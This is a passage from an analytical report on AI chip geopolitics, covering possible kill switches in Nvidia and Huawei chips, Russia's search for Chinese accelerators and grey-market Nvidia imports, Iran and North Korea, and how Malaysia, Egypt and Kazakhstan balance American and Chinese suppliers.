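A supplier could disable chips it had already delivered if they contained a hidden switch. China has raised this fear about American chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold to Chinese customers. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature".

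The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk and submit documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone reach or control them remotely, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit any kill switch built into a chip. It distinguished such a switch from monitoring tools and software patches that customers choose to use.

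Nvidia's denial is weak evidence on its own, because the company would lose sales if customers doubted it. But its argument about hackers also applies to Huawei. A kill switch in Ascend chips would endanger Chinese companies, which use most of these chips, because American intelligence agencies might find and use it. China could put the switch only in exported chips, but a buyer might then discover it by comparing those chips with ones sold in China.

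There is no known public technical evidence of a remote switch in an Ascend chip, but outsiders have published little that could reveal one. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) describes a teardown of the 910C by the research firm TechInsights, which identified the makers of its parts but was not a security test. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Beijing barred Chinese people and organisations from working with TechInsights or giving it data less than a week after the firm published its findings. Even a thorough teardown could miss a switch in the firmware, and a later update could add one.

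Huawei can certainly withhold updates, as any chipmaker can. This would hurt the partner slowly, and Huawei could easily deny doing it. A hidden switch, if one exists, would take effect at once, but China could probably use it only once before other buyers began to replace their chips. China might accept that loss in a war. In an ordinary dispute over a vote or a trade deal, slowing support would put pressure on the partner with much less risk to Huawei's sales.

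A third possibility is software that stops working unless the maker renews a licence. Before relying on the chips, a partner can test for this by disconnecting a few machines from the network and setting their clocks forward a year or two.

### Replies open to the partner

A partner that owns its chips can run them on a network with no outside connection. This blocks remote commands and stops Huawei from collecting data about the cluster, but it does not stop a timer already inside the machine or harmful code in an update that staff bring in on a drive. The partner can reduce the risk from updates by testing each one on a few machines first. Disconnecting the cluster also makes repairs slower, because Huawei's engineers have to visit or work from the partner's description of the fault.

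The partner can also keep copies of CANN's code, much of which Huawei has made public. Beijing would find it hard to take the published code back, because the draft export rules of October 2026 exempt public technology. Yu, a university researcher, used published code to repair the plug-in without waiting for Huawei, but it didn't help with faults in the compiled code beneath. The partner may also be unable to install its own firmware, because many processors accept only firmware with the maker's digital signature, and Ascend chips may do the same.

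Code is of little use without engineers who understand it, and they learn fastest while Huawei is still helping. A partner could require in the purchase contract that Huawei train its staff and let them run the cluster for part of each week. Huawei has some reason to agree, since skilled customers need less support and more people would be able to program its chips. Beijing might be less willing, because each engineer trained this way weakens a later threat to withdraw support.

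If Huawei did withdraw, a partner's safest response would be to leave its existing setup unchanged. A working combination of model, CANN and firmware can keep running for as long as the machines last, provided the partner has its own copy of the model's weights. A translation service might run like this for years. A user that wanted each new model would notice the loss of support sooner, because the next model might need kernels that nobody has written for its chips.

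## Russia, Iran and North Korea under American chip sanctions

Apart from China, Russia has the largest economy of any country that the United States refuses to supply with AI chips. Its biggest bank asked for Chinese chips in May 2026, but six months later the talks had produced no reported deal. Russia is the best available test of China's leverage, but an imperfect one because it still trains its models on Nvidia chips from before the war in Ukraine.

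### Russia's chips and factories

According to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, Russia trains its AI models on supercomputers it built before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The search company Yandex owns three of the largest, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, which together had roughly 3,700 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about eight months to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export rules.

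In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex and to Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI effort. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) says fire and smoke probably did serious damage to all three Yandex machines. Their cooling systems draw in outside air, which may have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. But a month later most services were running again and full repairs might take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), which also says the sites held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. It is unclear how many chips Yandex lost permanently.

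If all three machines were lost, Huawei could match their computing speed with less than 1% of the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, and Epoch AI counts an Ascend 950 as half an H100, so about 2,500 Ascend 950s would be enough.

Russia cannot make AI chips. Two Russian companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics, designed ordinary server processors, but TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan and stopped shipping after the invasion of Ukraine. More than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors were stuck there, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. CNews' *Деньги, продукты, планы* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Sberbank sent the government a strategy for a national microelectronics corporation that would combine the country's main chip factories. In October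 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI processors in state systems and critical infrastructure because Russia has none of its own (CNews).

### The Sberbank talks

Sberbank develops GigaChat, Russia's flagship language model. Its chief executive, German Gref, was in Beijing in May 2026 during a visit by President Vladimir Putin, and told Russian state television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, but did not say which ones. The most likely candidate was Huawei's Ascend 950, which ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order, Bryanski reported for Reuters on 20 May. ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion of the 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware. At 2026 prices, that would buy at least two-thirds of the 750,000 that Huawei planned to make that year.

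Sberbank would also have to move its software. In a mid-2026 Reuters story carried by Euronext, Sberbank executive Vedyakhin called CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, one of the secrets of the company's success. Vedyakhin also argued that users do not need models with billions of parameters and that the next step is to compress them. This view suits a bank that is short of chips, but it may still be right.

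In September, Gref said more bluntly that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the gap would last, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. He said the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing power. According to the newspaper Kommersant, he added that Chinese companies face no such limit. However, some Chinese companies are queuing for Huawei's chips.

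On 26 November Reuters reported that Gref's discussions in China had been inconclusive, citing one unnamed person who knew about them. "Inconclusive" could mean anything from a polite refusal to an unfinished negotiation. Sberbank unveiled a new version of GigaChat the same day, so the lack of a deal has not stopped its work on the model.

### Four possible reasons for the delay

Huawei's chip shortage alone could explain why a foreign bank is still waiting for chips. But Russia could make good use of a few thousand, and Beijing could find that many if it cared enough. Russia also fits Eric Xu's description of the unnamed countries that received very small quantities of chips from Huawei because they badly needed them.

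Fear of American sanctions is another plausible reason. The United States has blocked Sberbank from the dollar system since April 2022, and in December 2023 it authorized sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. Huawei has been under American restrictions since 2019, so it has less to lose than the banks that would process Sberbank's payment. The Russia Program reports that two Chinese foundries, SMIC and Hua Hong, are unwilling to make Russian-designed processors because they fear such sanctions, but it cites no source, so this is weak evidence.

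Beijing sometimes defends companies that trade with Russia. In July 2026, after the European Union adopted its 21st package of sanctions against Russia, China's commerce ministry barred Chinese exporters from sending dual-use goods to 14 European entities, according to *EU-China* (Mapelli, 2026). Such retaliation may make European governments more cautious, but it cannot restore a Chinese bank's access to dollars.

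Price is unlikely to be the only obstacle, because Sberbank is Russia's largest lender and Russian buyers already pay far more than others for Chinese goods. Beijing may have chosen to withhold the chips for political reasons, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with Washington while the two governments are discussing AI, or to save them as a favour for later. No report describes an order to do so.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
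|---|---|
| Shortage | Other foreign buyers wait too, and Sberbank gets chips when Huawei's output grows |
| Fear of sanctions | Chinese companies with little American business sell to Russia while others hold back |
| Price | Sberbank gets chips once it offers more money |
| Political choice | Similar buyers elsewhere get chips and Russia does not, whichever Chinese company it asks |

So far, there is solid evidence only for the shortage, and that evidence does not rule out the other explanations. Huawei's new rental service for foreign customers may help to distinguish between them. If Huawei rents to other foreign customers but refuses Sberbank, shortage will look like a poor explanation, although sanctions and politics will both remain possible.

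Ready-made systems with AI chips from smaller Chinese companies could reach the Russian market in 2027, according to Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026), although people in the industry do not yet expect them to replace Nvidia on a large scale. If these companies sell freely to Russia, Beijing probably has no general objection to Russia having the chips.

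### Nvidia chips through Hong Kong and Malaysia

Russia's main second source of AI chips is the grey market. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that advertise restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers on Telegram. One of them, Runli Tech of Foshan in southern China, offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in October 2026. The company said the servers were in Malaysia and would travel through Hong Kong to Russia.

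If each server held eight chips, as is usual, the offer came to 640 B300s. They would match about 4,300 of Huawei's 950DTs in peak 4-bit arithmetic and 1,280 in memory bandwidth. A single purchase could be worth more to Sberbank than a modest allocation from Huawei, and the chips would run its existing software.

Trade records show that Runli Tech has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies in the past three years, which makes its offers more credible. The offers still do not prove that it delivered what it advertised, because a reseller may advertise stock that it does not have. The company declined to comment to WireScreen.

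In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) track 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to Russia's war effort. They found that Hong Kong had taken over the trade in two important groups of chips, including processors, that sanctioning countries used to sell to Russia directly. They suggest that many of these chips are still Western products that now reach Russia by a longer route.

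That route seems to be narrowing. Imports of GPU servers without the manufacturer's consent have fallen sharply, according to Kodik figures in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). On 19 November Runli Tech warned customers that the new American licensing rule for Malaysia could create new obstacles. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* describes a "microchip hunger" among Russian companies, which are looking to Chinese alternatives.

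Beijing can influence this trade as well. Runli Tech is a Chinese company that advertises openly, and its chips pass through a Chinese port. China showed that it can keep Nvidia chips out of the mainland when it kept out the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. It could shut down companies that resell chips to Russia and present this as ordinary law enforcement, or even as a favour to Washington.

A Russian buyer is therefore more exposed to Chinese pressure than a list of its suppliers would suggest. Suppose it spends 50% of its computing budget on Huawei chips, 40% on Nvidia chips from Chinese resellers and 10% on chips that never pass through China. Under the earlier formula with *s* = 3, losing Huawei alone would multiply its computing costs by 1.4, and losing both Huawei and the resellers would multiply them by 3.2. The shares are invented, but the same reasoning would apply to any buyer whose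 smugglers operate from Chinese territory.

There is no public evidence that Beijing has restricted the resellers to put pressure on Moscow. American enforcement and the worldwide memory shortage are simpler explanations for the fall in imports.

### Computing power in Kazakhstan

After the drone attacks, Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is an obvious location. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin in Moscow on 26 November that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan, and that Yandex was already the country's largest employer. Gref regularly travels to Astana to discuss AI with Tokayev, according to Kommersant. Neither Sberbank nor Yandex has said whether it will move any computing to Kazakhstan.

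Kazakhstan can still buy Nvidia chips. The Kazakh group Freedom Holding said in October that it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 2,400 chips if each server holds eight. Russian companies would not need to smuggle chips if they could rent enough of them in Kazakhstan.

American rules make that difficult. The November 2026 rule on rented computing also covers companies from Russia, which is under an American arms embargo. The rule's licence threshold equals roughly 220 B300s, less than a tenth of Freedom's order. A Kazakh company that served Sberbank would also risk being sanctioned itself, however many chips were involved.

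A small amount of rented computing could still be useful for running models or experiments. It would make Russia a little less dependent on China, but Astana and Washington could interrupt the service. Russia's security services may be reluctant to send sensitive work abroad on those terms.

### The price of depending on China

The best-measured evidence of what dependence on China costs Russia comes from prices. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), by two economists at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, examines other countries' exports to Russia before and after the invasion. It first checks whether goods under Western sanctions had become more expensive than other goods. For China and Türkiye, which have not joined the sanctions, it then compares prices charged to Russia with prices charged to everyone else. This comparison helps filter out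 price increases that affected all of a country's customers, such as those caused by a rise in the cost of steel.

The prices Russia paid China for export-controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026). A Russian factory with the same dollar budget could buy 53% as much of these goods in 2024 as in 2021.

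The Moscow Times' reading of the 9% fits the study's design better than Ma's (2025). In *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, Ma takes the figure to be the rise in what other countries charged Russia. In one example Ma cites from the study, the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price per bearing doubled.

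Bargaining power explains only part of the price increase. The economists calculate prices by dividing the value of a shipment by its quantity, so the figure also rises if Russia starts buying better versions of the same product. Selling to Russia has also become riskier. Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik (2026), in *Trading around Geopolitics*, found that Turkish exporters faced a higher risk of not being paid, possible damage to their reputations and extra costs for payments in international currencies. The exporters raised their prices and more often asked for cash in advance. Chinese exporters probably did some of the same.

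Risinger and Hilgenstock find that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more than China's other customers paid, or roughly four times as much. Russia already paid a premium in 2021, possibly because it bought better goods or smaller quantities. The premium rose as the war went on and China's share of these imports grew from 25–30% to 75–85%. The premium did not jump when Washington threatened foreign banks with sanctions in December 2023, so the risk of sanctions probably does not fully explain it.

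Across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war. This is compatible with Russia paying four times China's usual price, because Chinese goods are often cheap, so that price may be well below four times the world average.

The premium also varies by product. It was near 300% in 2025 for computer-controlled machine tools, for which Russia has almost no alternative to China. It was smallest for integrated circuits and some other electronics. Russia can still get many Western chips through Hong Kong, which may hold Chinese prices down. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes. Their averages give most weight to goods Russia buys in large numbers, so a few thousand AI accelerators would hardly affect the averages.

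In a later research review, *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, Simola (2026) reports that Russian companies often find Chinese substitutes inferior to the goods they used before. She puts the extra rise in Chinese prices for sanctioned goods at 40–60% relative to other products, well below the headline figure of 87%.

The extra money goes to Chinese exporters, and nothing in these studies suggests that Beijing set the prices. If Wagner is right, prices this high may even reduce Beijing's political leverage.

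### Chinese models and "sovereign" AI

Putin wants Russia to have "sovereign" AI, and said in mid-2026 that it was one of only three countries able to develop their own models. He said such models can be used in government and defence. But Russian companies are increasingly choosing Chinese models. Customers of the cloud provider MTS Web Services used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). On Yandex's platform, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek together accounted for about 35% of tokens, compared with 7.5% for OpenAI's open models.

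Some models with Russian names are also built on Chinese ones. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its own family of models by training Qwen further on Russian text. The bank says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. The Russia Program says models from Yandex and Sberbank are reportedly adapted from Chinese ones too, but it does not say which.

This dependence is weaker than it looks because Russian companies run their own copies of the models on Russian servers. Adapting these models instead of training new ones also reduces Russia's need for Chinese chips. Maxim Oreshkin, a Kremlin official, argued at the same September conference as Gref that how people use a model matters more than improving it further. If Russia settles for using existing models, a shortage of training chips will harm it less.

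Chinese officials have discussed with Alibaba whether to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models' weights, T-Bank could keep using its current model but would have to build the next one on a different base model.

### Drones

Military AI often needs far less hardware than a chatbot. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses AI to find targets. Its computer was a small board from the Chinese company Leetop. The AI ran on the board's Nvidia Jetson Orin module, an American-designed, low-power processor made for robots.

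China has required export licences for certain drones and drone parts since September 2023. A year later, it banned the export of any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military use. These rules apply to every destination, not only Russia.

China remains Russia's main source of imported electronics, including for defence, Bryanski reports. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engines for a Russian attack drone were being shipped labelled as refrigeration units to avoid the attention of Western governments. Runli Tech advertises rugged laptops with Nvidia graphics chips for "military and special projects". China could do much more to enforce its own export rules, which gives Russia good reason not to provoke it.

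A strict Chinese embargo on drone parts would probably hurt Russia sooner than a refusal to sell it accelerators, because an army uses up drones every day while a supercomputer can last for years. Motors, batteries and cameras are too bulky to smuggle easily in the numbers a war requires, and few other countries could supply them. Processors are the hardest drone part to cut off, because a smuggler can carry hundreds of small modules in a suitcase.

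### What Russia can withhold

China's advantage over Russia in ordinary trade is close to Hirschman's textbook case. Ma cites figures from the consultancy Capital Economics showing that China supplies 50% of Russia's imports and buys 30% of its exports. Russia accounts for only 3% of China's exports and 5% of its imports.

Oil is Russia's most obvious means of retaliation. It provided roughly a fifth of China's imported crude in 2024, and a sudden loss would be painful. But Russia would struggle to threaten an embargo because it needs the income for its war and has few other large customers. China and India buy nearly 60% of its oil exports, which Simola says gives them considerable leverage in negotiations. Between 2023 and 2025, Russian oil sold for an average of $14 a barrel less than comparable North Sea oil, partly because of longer shipping routes and partly because the buyers were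 in a strong position.

Military technology may give Russia better leverage. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a system for detecting missile attacks, a field where Russia has decades of experience. Russia has also learned how drones and their software cope with jamming in a large war, and China has not fought one since 1979. Russia can share or withhold this knowledge without losing much income.

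Russia could also improve its relations with Washington. Ma reports that the Kremlin proposed business deals to the United States in 2025 as part of talks on ending the war and lifting sanctions. If those talks ever restored Russia's access to Nvidia chips, China would lose most of its leverage over Russia's AI programme. This possibility gives Beijing some reason not to press Russia too hard over chips.

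### Iran and North Korea

American embargoes also prohibit Iran and North Korea from buying American accelerators. Neither country publishes an inventory of its AI chips, so their options are easier to describe than their purchases.

North Korea's position is unusual because Chinese sales would also break United Nations sanctions. A Security Council resolution of December 2017, which China supported, bars all countries from supplying North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and chips. Any shipments of Ascend chips would have to be secret, and Beijing could cite the resolution to justify ending them at any time. North Korea already does nearly all its official trade with China, so chips would add little to Beijing's influence.

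Iran sells most of its exported oil to China, but it has had more ways to buy restricted goods elsewhere. Traders in Dubai have long been among its most important intermediaries. In August 2026 Vedomosti reported on the United Arab Emirates ending trade and financial dealings with Iran. If that lasts, Iranian buyers will probably have to rely more on sellers in China and Hong Kong.

Both countries have also used American AI without owning the chips. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI closed accounts that hackers linked to the two governments had used to do research, get help with code and draft deceptive emails. China has no control over accounts opened under false names, which are enough for a small team of hackers but cannot replace a national computing centre.

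## Malaysia, Egypt and Kazakhstan between Chinese and American suppliers

Malaysia, Egypt and Kazakhstan can lawfully buy American AI chips, unlike Russia, and in 2026 all three were also dealing with China over AI. Having two suppliers protects them from Chinese pressure, because they could turn to Nvidia if Huawei failed to deliver. But Washington can remove that protection by refusing licences, and it also tries to stop them buying from Huawei.

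### The American warning about Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, naming the 910B, 910C and 910D. The bureau reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology and without the required licence. A US export rule called General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from knowingly buying, selling, using or servicing a product obtained through such a violation. The bureau's reasoning would also cover the later 950.

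The Bureau first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates American export controls. Peddie's *Just say no to Huawei Ascend* describes this early version and lists the possible penalties as criminal charges, fines and the loss of export privileges. Within days, the Bureau revised the announcement to warn of the risks of using the chips instead of calling every use a violation. In the guidance itself, the Bureau still told companies that using Ascend chips without permission could break the law.

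China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the American measure might be breaking Chinese law on foreign sanctions. A company could therefore get into legal trouble in one country by obeying the other.

Losing export privileges would be worse than a fine for a state-owned telecommunications company, because it could no longer buy American servers, software or network equipment, most of which have nothing to do with AI. But punishing a friendly government's company over a purchase from China would harm the United States diplomatically. According to Stan, no government had yet openly defied the warning when Malaysia began to consider the 910C.

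### Malaysia's second system

Malaysia set aside 2 billion ringgit (about $480 million) in its 2026 budget for a "sovereign AI cloud" to keep government data under national control. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C chip but had signed nothing. A purchase would have made Malaysia's government the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

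Malaysian companies could still buy Nvidia chips without a licence at that time, so an American refusal cannot explain the interest in Huawei. The government saw the decision as purely commercial, according to one person quoted in Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg report, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*.

Fear of an American cutoff may also have played a part. In June, Washington briefly barred foreigners from the most advanced American models. A month later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to The Star's *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* (2026). A government that wants control over its own data has good reason to take such talk seriously.

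In late October Rubio called the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and said Washington wanted American companies to take part in the project, according to *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today. According to ifeng's Chinese summary of the story, *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), Rubio argued that Malaysia had made room for Huawei after awarding a 5G contract to the Swedish company Ericsson, so it could make room for American companies in AI. He proposed a group led by IBM that included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business.

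Malaysia's access to American chips became less secure on 16 November, when the Bureau announced the new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Bureau called the change a "logical extension" of its existing rules for Chinese companies, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026).

Malaysia told its data centres to comply with US AI chip rules. The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). That is about 200 times the budget of the sovereign project. Washington's leverage over Malaysia therefore comes mainly from these commercial data centres, many of which need a steady supply of Nvidia chips. The exemption for companies headquartered in the US protects some of these data centres,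 but not those of Malaysian companies.

Two days after the Bureau's announcement, President Trump and Anwar announced an American role in Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud. Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026) reports that the United States intended to provide $50 million in financing, along with technical help and training. *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also included Malaysia in a new programme to supply American AI clouds abroad.

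By 9 December Malaysia was preparing to build two systems, one with Chinese technology and one with American. According to ifeng, Malaysian officials disliked the request behind this plan but planned to comply, and American limits on chip exports would not affect the American-backed system.

Washington's pressure seems to have partly worked. Malaysia gave American companies a place in the project but did not exclude Huawei. The $50 million alone is a weak explanation, because it covers only about a tenth of the original budget and Malaysia now has to pay for running two systems. Rubio called before the licence rule came out, and there is no public report that he threatened to withhold chips. But he may not have needed to mention chips, because Malaysian officials knew how much their data centres depended on American goodwill.

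On 1 December Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. But he refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

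Having both a Huawei system and an American one should leave China with less leverage than having only Huawei's. By the earlier formula, even a second source with a 10% share greatly reduces the harm from a cutoff, provided it can expand and take over the work. Officials are still deciding which government data each system will hold. If they put all the secret files on Huawei's machines and never prepare to move them, the American system will be little help if Huawei stops providing support. Keeping a second copy of the data and testing the same programs on both systems would make the American system a usable backup, but would cost more.

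### Huawei's bid in Egypt

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid on an Egyptian government tender for AI data centres. Huawei would supply 1,408 of its Ascend 950-series chips for training and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two inference clusters, and finish within 12 months (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*).

The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah says the centres were meant for the military, surveillance and other government work. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, adds that they would support a national population database and the civil registry. A supplier that could slow or stop these systems would have leverage over the state's daily operations, even though the order was small.

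If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, they would equal about 300 of Nvidia's B300s in peak 4-bit arithmetic, or about 1,000 in memory bandwidth. They would cost $40 million at Epoch AI's assumed price. The training cluster would take about 205 days to do a run of 10^25 operations at 40% of its rated speed, so Egypt could use it to adapt existing models but not to train a leading one. The 600 inference chips could hold about 40 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which might be plenty for searching records or translating documents.

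The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September. Xi and Egypt's president agreed to expand cooperation on AI. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met American data-centre developers, and Egypt soon announced a $1 billion centre using Nvidia technology, according to Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*.

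That announcement did not settle the tender. *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) describes three companies' plan to rent out computing power, whereas Huawei had bid to build centres for the government. No result of the tender is publicly known. Egypt could send its ordinary government work to the Nvidia centre and still buy Huawei chips for the military.

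Lee gives the Nvidia centre's size as 200 megawatts, but Williams gives an initial capacity of 20 megawatts. If each B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 20 megawatts would run 10,000 of them and 200 megawatts would run 100,000. Buying 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion before any other expenses, so $1 billion probably pays for an early phase. Even that phase could have more than 30 times the arithmetic power of Huawei's offer.

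Egypt gained from Huawei's bid whether or not it buys anything from the company. The offer of about 2,000 chips prompted the State Department to organise a competing offer. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* that by late September Egypt's communications ministry was preparing a cooperation agreement with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups. The timing suggests that Huawei's bid made Egypt a higher priority for Washington, although American companies may have wanted the business anyway.

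A buyer can use a Chinese offer in this way only if the American side believes that Huawei will deliver. In 2025 Huawei offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia, but completed no deal. It offered its second-best model because it could not make enough of its best, the 910C. Within weeks of the Egyptian bid, Huawei postponed its global rollout. It could still have supplied Cairo with 2,008 chips, less than 1% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, but a promise of later expansion would have been harder to believe.

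### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan has joined both an American and a Chinese AI initiative. In June 2026 it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative on AI and supply chain security, in Washington. The declaration had 25 signatories by July. On 16 July, Kazakhstan and 28 other governments signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence institute RUSI in October 2026, says that no other country belonged to both.

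Most of Kazakhstan's known computing power comes from American chips. Its two national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and its main Kazakh-language models build on weights published by Meta. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the national telecommunications company signed framework agreements for a much larger project with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. The minister says the site, in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, will have 100,000 GPUs, including Nvidia's GB300 and its successor, Vera Rubin, at a planned cost of $10 billion. Work on the site has begun, and the minister plans to bring 186 megawatts into service in 2027.

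Kazakhstan needs American licences for these chips. Its first supercomputer was late because Washington had not yet approved the export. The government waited for approval rather than turning to Huawei, then planned a far larger purchase from the same supplier.

China can also offer technology and prestige. Its commerce ministry has promised WAICO members easier exports of some AI technology, and RUSI notes that Chinese companies supply parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI infrastructure. At the AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Tokayev stood at Xi's right in the group photograph and spoke second, before two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general. Such treatment is easy for Beijing to give, but Kazakhstan may value it because China is a powerful neighbour and a major customer.

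RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported in September that Washington has begun to signal that belonging to both groups may not be possible. Washington is not publicly known to have made chip licences conditional on leaving WAICO. If it did, Kazakhstan would have to weigh a planned $10 billion computing centre against Chinese goodwill and easier access to Chinese technology. Kazakhstan could probably still buy some Chinese equipment after leaving WAICO, but Huawei could not come close to replacing the Nvidia chips.

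Washington may also worry about who uses the chips, since Kazakhstan has invited Russian companies to expand there. That gives it a reason unrelated to China to put conditions on each licence.

### Whether refusal pushes buyers towards Huawei

In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that American restrictions let Huawei take over foreign markets. "If we stop participating in a market, someone else will step in," he said, as Peddie reports. Huang had an interest in selling more chips, but he could still be right. The usual reply is that Huawei barely meets demand at home and has too few chips to replace Nvidia.

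The table shows roughly how many Huawei chips each of the three countries would need to replace its planned American supply, if every Nvidia chip is a B300 and the whole $50 million for Malaysia goes on chips. The last column gives these numbers as percentages of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The lower percentage is for matching the Nvidia chips' total memory bandwidth, and the higher one is for matching their total speed at 4-bit arithmetic.

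| Planned American supply | Nvidia chips | 950DTs for equal bandwidth | 950DTs for equal arithmetic | Share of Huawei's 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American money for Malaysia's second system | 1,250 | 2,500 | 8,400 | 1–3% |
| First phase of Egypt's Nvidia centre | 10,000 | 20,000 | 68,000 | 6–21% |
| Kazakhstan's Ekibastuz plan | 100,000 | 200,000 | 675,000 | 63–211% |

Huawei could replace the American part of Malaysia's sovereign project if Beijing considered it important. Replacing the chips planned for Ekibastuz would take most of a year's output of 950DTs for inference alone, and more than two years' output to match the arithmetic needed for training. Commercial data centres in Malaysia would need many more. The reply to Huang is therefore strong for large commercial centres but weak for small government systems, which handle police, military and population records.

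None of the three countries is an example of an American refusal to supply chips pushing a buyer into dependence on China. Malaysia leaned towards Huawei while it had unrestricted access to Nvidia chips, and accepted an American system after the licence rule. Kazakhstan waited when its licence was late. In Egypt, an offer from Huawei led Washington to make a better one. But Washington was offering supply to all three, so we can learn little from them about the effects of outright refusal.

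Russia shows more clearly what happens when the United States refuses to sell chips. Sanctions led its largest bank to ask for chips in Beijing, which supports Huang's argument, although the lack of any reported deal supports the reply to it. American refusal creates demand for Chinese chips, but Huawei has had too few to sell for that demand to create much dependence on China. If Huawei's output grows as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic projection for 2030, buyers refused by the United States will be more likely to get chips from China.

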